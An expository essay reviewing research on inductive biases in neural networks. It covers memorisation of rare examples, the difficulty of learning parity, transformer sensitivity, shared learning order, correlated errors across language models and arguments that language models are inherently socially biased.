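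Models sometimes repeat answers that were not common in the original training text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories used after pretraining. Elias is not the most common name in English fiction, so a pattern's frequency in a small, late set of examples can evidently outweigh its frequency overall. Models can also repeat one answer when there is no majority answer to favour. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to pick among equally likely options, over 94% of calls produced the same one.

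Preference training seems to suppress less typical answers without erasing them. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the original model's diversity. The stated probabilities may not be essential, because asking for all the answers worked about as well or better in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026).

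### Memorising the long tail

Large networks also learn many patterns that occur only once. They can even fit arbitrary labels, and Shah and colleagues' networks relied on one feature and memorised most of the examples it left ambiguous. Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that such memorisation may be necessary for good accuracy. He counts an example as memorised if a model trained on it labels it correctly but a model trained without it probably would not.

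His argument concerns data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of bird picture, no rule connects one kind's label to another's, and the training set has 10,000 pictures. About 37% of the kinds will appear exactly once in the training set, and about 37% of new pictures will belong to those kinds. A learner that memorises the single training examples will label those new pictures correctly, provided the training labels are correct, but one that dismisses the examples as flukes will have to guess.

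The threshold of eight occurrences for an irregular verb is based only on the bits saved on the training text. Feldman arrives at a different policy because he counts errors on new examples and includes no penalty for storage. Networks that memorise examples they see only once are closer to Feldman's learner, so the threshold is a poor guide to what a large network will eventually store.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical check of Feldman's theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that the formal results assume special settings and may not apply to typical datasets. Memorising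 can also do harm if many labels are wrong.

All of this is consistent with the first half of premise 2, since a network can learn common patterns first and memorise the rare ones later. Whether it memorises the rare ones depends on training. Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures many times, whereas a language model may train on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has little chance of memorising a fact found in a single document.

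## Explicit, ambiguous and context-dependent information

Premise 3 is that networks represent explicit information more strongly than ambiguous or context-dependent information. It treats ambiguity and context-dependence as one property, but they are different, and so is the evidence about each.

### What the terms mean

Information is explicit in a network if a simple readout can recover it from the network's activity. The usual readout is linear, which means it multiplies each unit's activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Whether information is explicit depends on the layer. A linear readout of the pixels can't reliably tell a swan's shape from a bear's. But if a classifier classifies shapes correctly, shape must be explicit in its last layer before the output, because the output is a linear readout of that layer.

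An input is ambiguous if it permits several answers. "The chicken is ready to eat" can describe a hungry bird or a cooked one, and the sentence doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

A feature is context-dependent if what it indicates about the label depends on other parts of the input. A pure example is exclusive-or (XOR), where the label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. If the bits are random, knowing one of them still leaves the label equally likely to be 0 or 1, so neither bit alone carries any information about it. XOR is not ambiguous, however, because the two bits together determine the label.

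Most context-dependence is milder. In the earlier example, where whiteness means a bear in snow and a swan elsewhere, suppose one white animal in ten is standing in snow. The rule "white means swan" is then correct for 90% of white animals, so a network can greatly lower its loss before it takes the snow into account.

More context can also remove ambiguity. "The chicken is ready to eat, so scatter some corn" has only one sensible reading, but a reader has to combine the two halves to reach it.

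### Easy and hard features in one network

A fair test of premise 3 needs a network that has learned explicit and context-dependent features equally well. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a four-layer fully connected network trained on 32-bit strings. One output had to copy a particular bit, which is easy because the input makes it explicit. Another had to give the parity of four other bits, which is hard because none of the four is informative without the rest. The remaining 27 bits were noise.

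The two features were independent and had separate outputs, so they did not compete to predict one label, unlike the digits and photographs in Shah and colleagues' experiments. After training, the network got both features right on every new string.

The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last layer before the output each feature accounted for:

variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error when predicting the activity from the feature) / (total variance of the activity)

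Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the variance and the hard one 10%. A linear readout can still recover both perfectly, so a feature's share of the variance measures how strongly the network represents it, not how accurately.

*Representation biases*, the follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the trained network, and the hard one only about 5%. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance explained by that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard one.

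The weak signal still affected the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in activity between strings with and without a feature, and added a multiple of it to the network's activity or subtracted it. This could reverse all the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected if that feature accounts for less of the activity.

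One cause of the imbalance is the order of learning. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can compute XOR by checking that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These intermediate results also produce activity, but the measure of the hard feature includes only activity that tracks the final answer.

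To allow for this, the researchers counted all activity that depended on any combination of the hard feature's input bits. The gap stayed large if the network had learned both features together, but vanished if it had learned the hard one first. Some of the apparent preference for explicit information therefore comes from how researchers measure it, and much of the rest comes from the easy feature's head start in training.

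Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This agrees with premise 2, but part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts the activity by a fixed amount whenever it is present, it contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples that contain it. This is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. The test strings had the same proportions as the training strings, so a rare feature would explain little more than a third as much variance even if the network responded to it just as strongly.

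### Other networks and tasks

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the measurement on several types of network, and the strongest feature was not always the easiest:

| Network | Task | Strongest feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | Copy one bit; give the parity of four others | The single bit |
| Transformer, just before the output | Classify strings of nested brackets | Type of the first bracket |
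| Transformer, end of the encoder | Same | Maximum nesting depth |
| Convolutional, no residual connections | Name an object's colour, texture and shape | Colour |
| Convolutional, with residual connections | Same | Shape |

In these transformers, the encoder reads the input and a separate decoder produces the answers. A bracket's nesting depth is context-dependent because it depends on the brackets before it. In a similar test with English sentences, sentence structure was the strongest feature in the encoder, while noun identities were the strongest near the output. A noun can take many values, while a feature such as present or past tense takes only two, and the researchers suspect that the number of possible answers matters near the output.

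The image classifiers with residual connections are a clear exception to the idea that networks represent the easiest features most strongly. Like the other classifiers, they learned colour first and shape last, but they represented shape most strongly. Even fully connected networks trained with both the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, came to favour the hard feature slightly, but only at the very end of training.

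A better test of context-dependence used pictures of three objects. The networks had to identify the properties of one object and report whether the other two matched in colour, texture or shape. Matching resembles XOR, since the colour of one object does not reveal whether the other has the same colour. Both types of convolutional network represented the single object's properties more strongly than the matches, but the difference had almost disappeared by the last layer before the output. Lampinen and colleagues consider this the most consistent bias in the vision experiments.

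### Reading a network's function from its activity

Researchers who want to know what a network or a brain is computing often look for the largest patterns in its activity. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which activity varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of a network's activity, its answers about the easy feature remained perfect, but those about the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until at least four components were restored. Someone who plotted only the top two components would conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

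Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. A common method checks whether two systems respond similarly to the same pairs of inputs. By this measure, two networks that both computed parities were less similar to each other than to a network that only copied bits. A close match between a network and a brain might therefore show only that they share some easy features.

The imbalance also affects new classifiers trained on the network's activity. The researchers trained these classifiers to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were only weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy one. A network that has learned both features can therefore still bias later classifiers towards one of them.

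These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues on ImageNet classifiers as evidence from a more natural setting. Simple features tended to appear earlier in training and matter more to the classifiers' decisions, but complex features also influenced those decisions.

### Why parity defeats gradient descent

A network may never learn a context-dependent feature that combines more than a few bits. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) explains why for parity. Suppose the label, coded as 1 or −1, is the parity of an unknown subset of d bits. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated.

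Let h be the true parity and f the network's output. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is

average of f(x)∇f(x) − average of h(x)∇f(x)

Only the second term depends on which parity is the true one. It measures how strongly ∇f, the response of the output to the weights, correlates with h. Because the 2^d parities are mutually uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations can add up to no more than G², the mean squared size of ∇f. On average across possible targets, then,

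variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2^d

For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that distinguishes one parity from another is typically at most about G/33,000, and random differences between batches of examples can easily hide it. In the accompanying experiment, a network large enough to represent any parity did no better than chance at around 30 bits. The bound holds for every architecture, so adding layers or units does not help.

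The same reasoning explains why small parities are learnable. Twenty bits contain 4,845 groups of four, so if the network has to find the right group, the informative part of the gradient can be as large as about G/70. Context-dependence alone doesn't prevent gradient descent from learning a pattern, but the signal gets weaker as more bits matter only in combination.

This argument applies to a randomly chosen parity, so a fixed one, such as the parity of all the bits, might still be easy to learn. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer learn nothing meaningful from any fixed parity above some minimal size, assuming a version of gradient descent with added noise. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently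 with small enough batches and carefully chosen starting weights. The difficulty therefore comes from how people ordinarily train networks, and gradient-based training can avoid it.

### Transformers and sensitivity

Attention gives transformers an additional difficulty with parity. At each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors from all positions. If the weights are spread evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one bit moves the average by only about a thousandth, even though it reverses the parity.

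Layer normalisation can magnify such small differences, so a transformer can compute parity in principle. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that one layer is not enough and constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity even without layer normalisation. However, Hahn and Rofin (2024) show in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that for parity, either the weights or the magnification must grow with the length of the input. On long inputs, a tiny change to the weights then changes many of the answers, so the solutions are isolated points that training by gradient descent is unlikely to reach.

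Recurrent networks, which process the input one element at a time and update an internal memory, learn parity easily. They only need to store whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and flip that value at each new 1.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at how sensitivity varies from one input to another. They count the strings whose label survives any single bit flip. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and random weights, they prove that for all sufficiently long inputs of N bits there are almost surely at least

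N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings. A function with fewer cannot be what the transformer computes. Three functions show what this rules out:

| Function | Flips that change the label, on average | Strings that survive any flip | Do transformers learn it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | None | Yes, at moderate lengths |
| Majority of the bits | Grows as √N | Most | Yes, at moderate lengths |
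| Parity | N | None | No |

The theorem rules out copying the first bit as firmly as it rules out computing parity, even though the first bit is completely explicit. Yet transformers easily learn to copy it at practical lengths. Kövér and colleagues stress that the theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, possibly longer than any in use. In their experiments, which are more informative about ordinary inputs, transformers with random weights computed functions in which most strings had low sensitivity, and this tendency persisted after training.

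Majority, like parity, depends on every bit, but in majority each bit is slightly informative by itself. If one of 101 random bits is a 1, the chance that 1s are in the majority rises from 50% to about 54%. Transformers can evidently combine information from the whole input, but they struggle when the label depends heavily on each individual bit.

### Learning from noisy examples

Two 2026 studies tested whether this preference for low sensitivity helps or harms learning from noisy data. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined noise in the inputs. The researchers computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped some of the string's bits at random. They trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the noisy strings and tested them on clean ones.

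When the label was the majority of three or five relevant bits and noise was modest, the typical transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did. But on random functions of five to eight relevant bits, transformers usually failed to find the true function, even though their predictions on noisy strings were nearly as good as possible.

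The best rule for noisy inputs may differ from the true one. Suppose the label is 1 only if four particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 20% chance of being flipped. If all four bits appear as 1, the probability that they were all 1 originally is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every string, and a learner that minimises its loss will ignore the input. Averaging over possible originals usually makes the best rule less sensitive than the true one. For parity, and for majority with an odd number of bits, however, the best rule for noisy strings is the true function itself.

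So far, the loss alone could explain the transformers' failure. Peters and colleagues therefore chose a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive one had almost the same error on noisy strings. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, but they memorised the training examples instead. With an added loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the reward was neither too large nor too small. This is good evidence that transformers tend to learn insensitive functions even when a more sensitive one has almost the same loss. However, the evidence comes from one specially chosen function, and natural data may not contain enough noise to produce the effect.

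*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks when some training labels were wrong. The task was to find the parity of half the bits in a string. Transformers handled wrong labels better, but fully connected networks could learn the task on longer strings. With 8,000 correctly labelled examples, both could learn it on 16-bit strings. With 80,000, the fully connected network could learn it on 22-bit strings.

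The transformer got worse with more data if the number of training steps stayed the same. On strings of 18 bits, it got 76% of new examples right after training on 8,000 strings, but only 50% after training on 80,000. It had not fitted the larger training set, so the problem was slow learning rather than poor generalisation. With ten times as many steps, it reached 100%. The comparison between the architectures is less reliable, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation and learning rates.

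Paren's results also qualify the earlier finding that a network trained on a fifth of all ten-bit strings learned the wrong function instead of parity. Both of Paren's networks learned the correct rule from about an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, although they could have memorised the examples instead. A preference for structured functions helped them learn a rule in which no single bit is informative.

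### Ambiguity and the loss

Ambiguity raises a different issue, because an ambiguous input has no single correct answer for the network to find. Suppose 70% of readers take a sentence one way and 30% the other. If a model gives the majority reading a probability p, its expected cross-entropy loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.7.

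| Probability given to the majority reading | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

Cross-entropy therefore rewards a model for keeping both readings in the right proportions, and it penalises near-certainty more than complete indecision. This assumes that the training labels reflect what readers think. If someone replaces their votes with the majority's answer before training, the best prediction becomes 1 for that reading and 0 for the other. A large network may also become certain by memorising a sentence that it sees only once, with one label.

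A model that has learned the right proportions can still leave the minority reading out of its answers. If it always outputs the most likely answer, the minority reading never appears, whereas sampling answers according to their probabilities would produce it 30% of the time. Preference training can reduce that share further if raters favour typical text. Neither effect shows that the network failed to represent the minority reading.

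Other losses do remove ambiguity during training. Suppose a model must forecast, with one number, a quantity that will be 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. A forecast of 3 minimises the expected squared error, though it will certainly be wrong, and a forecast of 0 minimises the expected absolute error. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, forecasting models trained with such losses tend to predict the mean or median of the possible outcomes, while those trained with cross-entropy do so much less. The paper compares Chronos, which uses cross-entropy, with its successor Chronos-Bolt, which does not. Zhang and Gilpin found the older model more accurate on chaotic systems, which can jump between quite different patterns, even though Chronos-Bolt was meant to be an improvement.

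AmbiEnt, which Liu, Wu and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of how language models handle ambiguity. It contains 1,645 examples in which an ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from another. Human judges accepted only 32% of GPT-4's attempts to write out the possible readings, compared with 90% of the readings in the dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can infer little from this figure about current models. The figure also measures whether a model can explain an ambiguity, which is harder than assigning sensible probabilities to what might come next.

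### How language models use context

Language models depend on context for almost everything they do, which is the strongest objection to premise 3 as a general claim. Older systems represented a word with the same list of numbers wherever it occurred. In a transformer, attention mixes in information from the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different representation next to "river" than next to "loan". A model that ignored context would predict the next word badly and so have a high loss.

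Models can also pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. If a prompt labels several film reviews "blue" when they are positive and "green" when they are negative, a capable model will label the next review the same way. Swapping the colours in the examples should reverse the model's answer for the same review. The shift ciphers from the previous section are context-dependent too, since the same coded letters stand for different words depending on the shift the prompt specifies. GPT-4 could use that context, but how well it did depended on how common the shift was.

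Ordinary language also rarely resembles a large parity. The word "river" by itself helps show which meaning of "bank" is intended, just as each bit by itself gives some information about a majority. Negation is more like parity, because each "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but people seldom use more than two or three at once.

When a task does require a long parity, intermediate steps can make it manageable. Hahn and Rofin report that the sharp, isolated solutions disappear if a transformer has a scratchpad for partial results. It can then record the parity so far after each bit, so every step is an XOR of two bits, the last result and the next input. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw a similar benefit in training. Their network was given several pictures of sloping lines and had to output the parity of the number that sloped upwards. With many pictures, it made no progress when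 trained only on the final answer, but it learned quickly when each picture had its own label.

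## Bias in one system and bias in a training paradigm

A network may tell swans from bears by colour because of how people generally train networks, or because of an accident in one training run. Premise 4 is that the training paradigm causes such biases, so testing it means finding out where a bias comes from.

A bias can exist at four levels. The first is a single trained model. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so one run may produce a network that relies on colour and the next a network that relies on shape. The second is a recipe, a particular combination of dataset, architecture, optimiser and objective. A bias at this level appears in nearly every run. The third is neural networks trained by gradient descent, whatever the recipe. The fourth is any learner that compresses data by summarising many examples in a shorter rule. Such learners include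 decision trees, which sort inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions, and the ideal learner in the description-length account.

### Changing one element at a time

Researchers can find what a bias depends on by changing one part of the training setup, retraining and checking whether the bias remains. They can start with the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, then vary the dataset, architecture, optimiser and objective. If the bias disappears with a new seed, it was specific to one model. If it persists across seeds but disappears with a new optimiser, it depended on the old optimiser. If it persists through every change to the network and its training, researchers can next test a learner that isn't a neural network.

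This test can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same bias. Large starting weights, for example, weaken the preference for simple functions in tanh networks but hardly at all in ReLU networks. Someone who starts from a ReLU network with small weights and changes only the activation function, or only the size of the starting weights, would conclude that neither matters.

The replacement also has to differ in whatever is suspected of causing the bias. All the architectures Shah and colleagues compared learned by gradient descent, so their shared preference for linear features can't show whether gradient descent is responsible.

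### A hiring model and rare careers

Suppose a company trains a network to predict the performance rating, from 0 to 100, that an applicant would get after a year in the job. The training records cover 10,000 employees, including 20 former sailors. The sailors' ratings average 75 and everyone else's average 60. The network predicts an average of 63 for new applicants who used to be sailors, but the ones the company hires average 75, as the earlier sailors did, so the network underrates them by 12 points.

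| Change | Likely cause if the underrating disappears |
| --- | --- |
| New random seed | Chance in the first training run |
| New records from the same company | The particular people in the first set |
| Records from a company with many former sailors | Rarity, or something peculiar to the first company |
| Different architecture or optimiser | The component that changed |
| Objective that gives more weight to errors on rare careers | The averaging in the original objective |
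| Decision trees instead of a network | Something about neural networks |

Each change needs to be tested over several runs. If underratings range from 0 to 25 points across 20 seeds, a single run with a new architecture that gives 5 points is very weak evidence that the change had an effect.

Suppose the underrating survives everything except the changes that make sailors more common or give them more weight. The cause may then be a caution that many good learners share. Twenty people are few enough for their high average to be partly luck, so a sensible prediction lies between their average and everyone else's:

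prediction = (n × group average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and k sets how much weight the overall average gets. With n = 20 and k = 80, the prediction is (20 × 75 + 80 × 60) / 100 = 63, the same as the network's. In the standard statistical model, the best k is the variance of ratings within a career divided by the variance of average ratings across careers, so a large k is right if careers usually differ little.

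Pulling predictions toward the average in this way underrates rare careers only if the people in them do better than average. If another group of 20 averaged 45, the same formula would predict 57 and overrate them by 12 points. A model that underrates all rare careers, whether people in them do well or badly, must have some other bias. One possibility is that the ratings themselves are unfair, as were the past decisions used to train Amazon's hiring tool.

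### Networks learn examples in a similar order

The most thorough use of this test concerns the order in which networks learn. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starting weights. After each pass through the data, they calculated the share of the 27 networks that classified each picture correctly.

If networks with 60% accuracy learned independently, most pictures would be classified correctly by roughly 60% of the networks. Instead, nearly all the networks got the same pictures right and wrong throughout training. As accuracy improved, pictures moved from the group that almost every network got wrong to the group that almost every network got right.

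Averaging a picture's share over training gives a score for how early networks learn it. These scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older design that makes almost twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned harder ones. The order also held across different optimisers, learning rates, activation functions and starting weights. Networks trained on different random portions of a dataset learned a shared set of test pictures in almost exactly the same order.

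The shared order therefore extends well beyond a single training recipe. However, it vanished when Hacohen and colleagues used certain artificial data, such as striped patches in 12 overlapping classes that differed in angle and colour. Networks learned to classify these patches, but each learned them in its own order. The shared order also vanished when the researchers gave natural photographs random labels, which networks can only memorise. So a common order requires some structure in the data.

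The data alone do not determine the order either, because a different learner can learn the same pictures in a different order. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones (here linear classifiers), learned CIFAR-10 pictures in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When it received features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, its accuracy rose dramatically but the correlation fell to 0.05. AdaBoost differs from a network in too many ways for this comparison to identify which difference matters.

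### How the data and gradient descent produce the order together

A later paper explains part of this. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, studied networks without activation functions, which can only compute linear functions. They described each image by its principal components, the directions in which the pixels of the whole dataset vary most. For wide networks early in training, the weight on component j after t steps is approximately

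λ_jᵗ × starting weight + (1 − λ_jᵗ) × best weight, with λ_j = 1 − ηd_jL

where η is the learning rate, L the number of layers and d_j a measure of how much the data vary along component j. The more they vary, the smaller λ_j is and the sooner the network forgets its random starting weight. The labels do not appear in λ_j at all. Every such network therefore learns the strongest components first, whatever it has to classify, and two networks that see the same images go through them in the same order.

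The researchers removed this effect by whitening the images, which rescales the components so the data vary equally along all of them. In linear networks, the agreement between separately trained groups fell sharply. In VGG-19, an ordinary nonlinear network, whitening had much less effect overall, but it halved the correlation for the fifth of the pictures that networks learn fastest. So principal components account for much of the shared learning order at the start of training and for less of it later.

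If spectral bias explains the rest of the shared order, networks should learn a picture early when its nearest neighbours belong to the same class, because a slowly varying function can classify it. Hacohen and Weinshall found only a moderate correlation of this kind on three smaller datasets when they compared pictures by their pixels, and none on a set of 20 ImageNet classes. The correlation was stronger when they compared pictures by the activity in a trained network's last layer before the output, but that activity is a result of learning. The shared order is good evidence that networks have preferences in common, but weaker evidence that they prefer low frequencies.

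### Language models that make the same mistakes

For language models, the evidence covers many more systems, but with much less control over what differs between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

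Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. But on the larger leaderboard, a regression estimates about 40% agreement even between two models of average accuracy that share neither company nor architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, including those from different companies.

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A model that doesn't know the capital of Australia is more likely to choose Sydney than Darwin. If 75% of errors on every question went to one wrong answer, 15% to another and 10% to the last, two models that err independently would agree on 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The higher agreement among accurate models may also come partly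 from faulty questions, since good models will all give the same answer and be marked wrong if the official answer is mistaken.

Their hiring simulation shows why agreement between models matters, whatever its cause. Twenty language models rated 60 résumés against job descriptions, and each simulated company interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the companies used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and the simulation did not look specifically at rare careers. But if most models did underrate former sailors, applying to a company with a different model would usually not help them.

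### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Different models can also give similar responses when a request has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for an advertisement for phone cases, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

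Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that responses to different requests are bound to differ. They compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8, the level the earlier paper treats as a sign of convergence. The earlier paper's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

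Metaphors about time show both the effect and why it is hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 of them from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. In 2,150 responses from 43 other models, which the original researchers supplied, the share was 90.2%. Both shares are high, but neither team asked people for metaphors, so there is no human rate to compare them with. Wenger and Kenett did include people in a study cited by Kim and colleagues, and found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

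### Shared bias or shared data

Two models that give the same answer may have similar inductive biases, or they may have learned from the same text. The river metaphor is old and common in English, so any learner that reproduces the frequencies of English text will produce it often. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest shared data sources or training text written by other models. The main regression in *Correlated Errors* has no variable for training data, so some of the agreement it attributes to company or architecture may come from shared text.

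Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several types of learner on each of two bodies of text that come from different sources and don't overlap. The text would be the main cause if different types of learner made the same errors on the same text, and the learner would be the main cause if similar learners did so on different text. Splitting one dataset at random, as in the experiment on learning order, isn't enough, because both halves have the same common patterns. The comparison with AdaBoost comes closer because it used the same pictures with a different learner, and the agreement largely disappeared.

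### One recipe, different models

Evidence that models from a single recipe can differ also counts against premise 4. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that score alike on ordinary test data but behave differently when conditions change. The only difference in how these models were trained may be the random seed.

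The hiring model shows how this can happen. Suppose the company only wants a yes or no for each applicant, and 0.2% of applicants are former sailors. Getting all of them wrong instead of right lowers a model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Two runs of the recipe could therefore score 90.0% and 90.1% but treat sailors in opposite ways. If the company then opened an office in a port, only one of the models would work well there.

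The finding that separately trained networks get the same pictures right need not conflict with this, because those networks were classifying test pictures from the same source as their training pictures. When Hacohen and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 networks unfamiliar images, the networks agreed less the further the images were from the training data, though always more than random labelling would produce. Training pushes every network towards the right answer on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones only their inductive biases make them agree.

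Underspecification is compatible with a shared preference for simple features. Nearly every run may rely on colour if colour is much simpler than shape, while the random seed may determine which feature a run uses when two are about equally simple. Because of underspecification, another run might have failed differently or not at all, so one model's failure under new conditions is not enough to infer a bias of the paradigm.

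### Resnik's argument from design

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias follows from how language models work and can't be removed without changing their design. He defines harmful bias as a model's output depending on information that it is wrong to use, such as a person's gender. (His formula for this is inverted, so it gives the greatest bias when the information changes nothing, but his argument doesn't depend on the formula.) This is social bias, not inductive bias, although he sees the two as related.

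Resnik's argument starts from the premise that a language model's goal is to match the probabilities of human text as closely as possible. That describes pretraining well, but developers can still choose the text. Resnik assumes a vast and largely unselected sample of writing, a single model for all purposes and no evidence besides text. He accepts that his conclusion may change if those assumptions do, and models that also learn from images already depart from the last one.

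He then argues that a model can't match human text so well without capturing much of what lies behind it, including people's prejudices as well as their grammar. Few researchers would deny this, but a model can capture a prejudice without acting on it. It has to represent sexism to predict what a sexist character in a novel will say, or to recognise a sexist remark.

The model cannot distinguish patterns that are acceptable to use from those that are not, because in the training text they are all words that tend to occur together. Resnik gives three facts about nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the meaning of "nurse". The second just happens to be true, and there is nothing wrong with using it. The third is also true, but it would be wrong to use it to assume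 that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

One objection is that the text does contain traces of the difference. People write about male nurses, but hardly ever about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare. They also write at length about stereotypes and why relying on them is wrong. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinction, but replies that a model's ability to explain it wouldn't settle the matter. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models described African Americans positively when asked directly, yet showed prejudice against text written in African American dialect. This is good evidence that fair answers can coexist with unfair behaviour, but it doesn't show that every learner of this kind must behave that way.

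The last step in the argument is that later training cannot fully correct the problem. Preference training relies on a fairly small group of raters, whose judgements vary and whose standards may soon be out of date. The penalty for moving far from the original model also helps preserve unwanted patterns learned in pretraining, but it does not make them permanent. With penalty strength β, a stereotyped answer that starts out nine times as likely as a neutral one becomes equally likely once the neutral answer's reward is higher by β × ln 9, or about 2.2β. A larger difference makes the neutral answer more likely. The more serious problem is that raters can only reward what they see, and in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments the prejudice did not show in the answers people would normally check.

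Critics also asked Resnik for evidence of actual harm. He admits that systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory were surprisingly hard to find, but argues that laboratory evidence would be enough to delay a drug. He answers the objection that people are biased too by saying that the bias of language models is "a fact about their design, and designs can be changed".

The argument strongly supports the claim that models built this way will retain some harmful bias, but not that the amount must stay large. It also doesn't support the idea that networks prefer simple functions. Its first three steps concern the objective and the data, so they would also apply to a learner with no such preference, provided it matched human text equally well.

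### Structural and unavoidable

The different kinds of evidence reach different levels:

| Evidence | Level it reaches |
| --- | --- |
| Models from one recipe that fail in different ways | One trained model |
| Shared order of learning | Neural networks trained by gradient descent, on natural data |
| Shared errors and similar answers | Today's language models, with bias and shared data still entangled |
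| Resnik's argument | Any learner that closely matches unselected human text |
| Cautious predictions for small groups | Any learner that compresses data |

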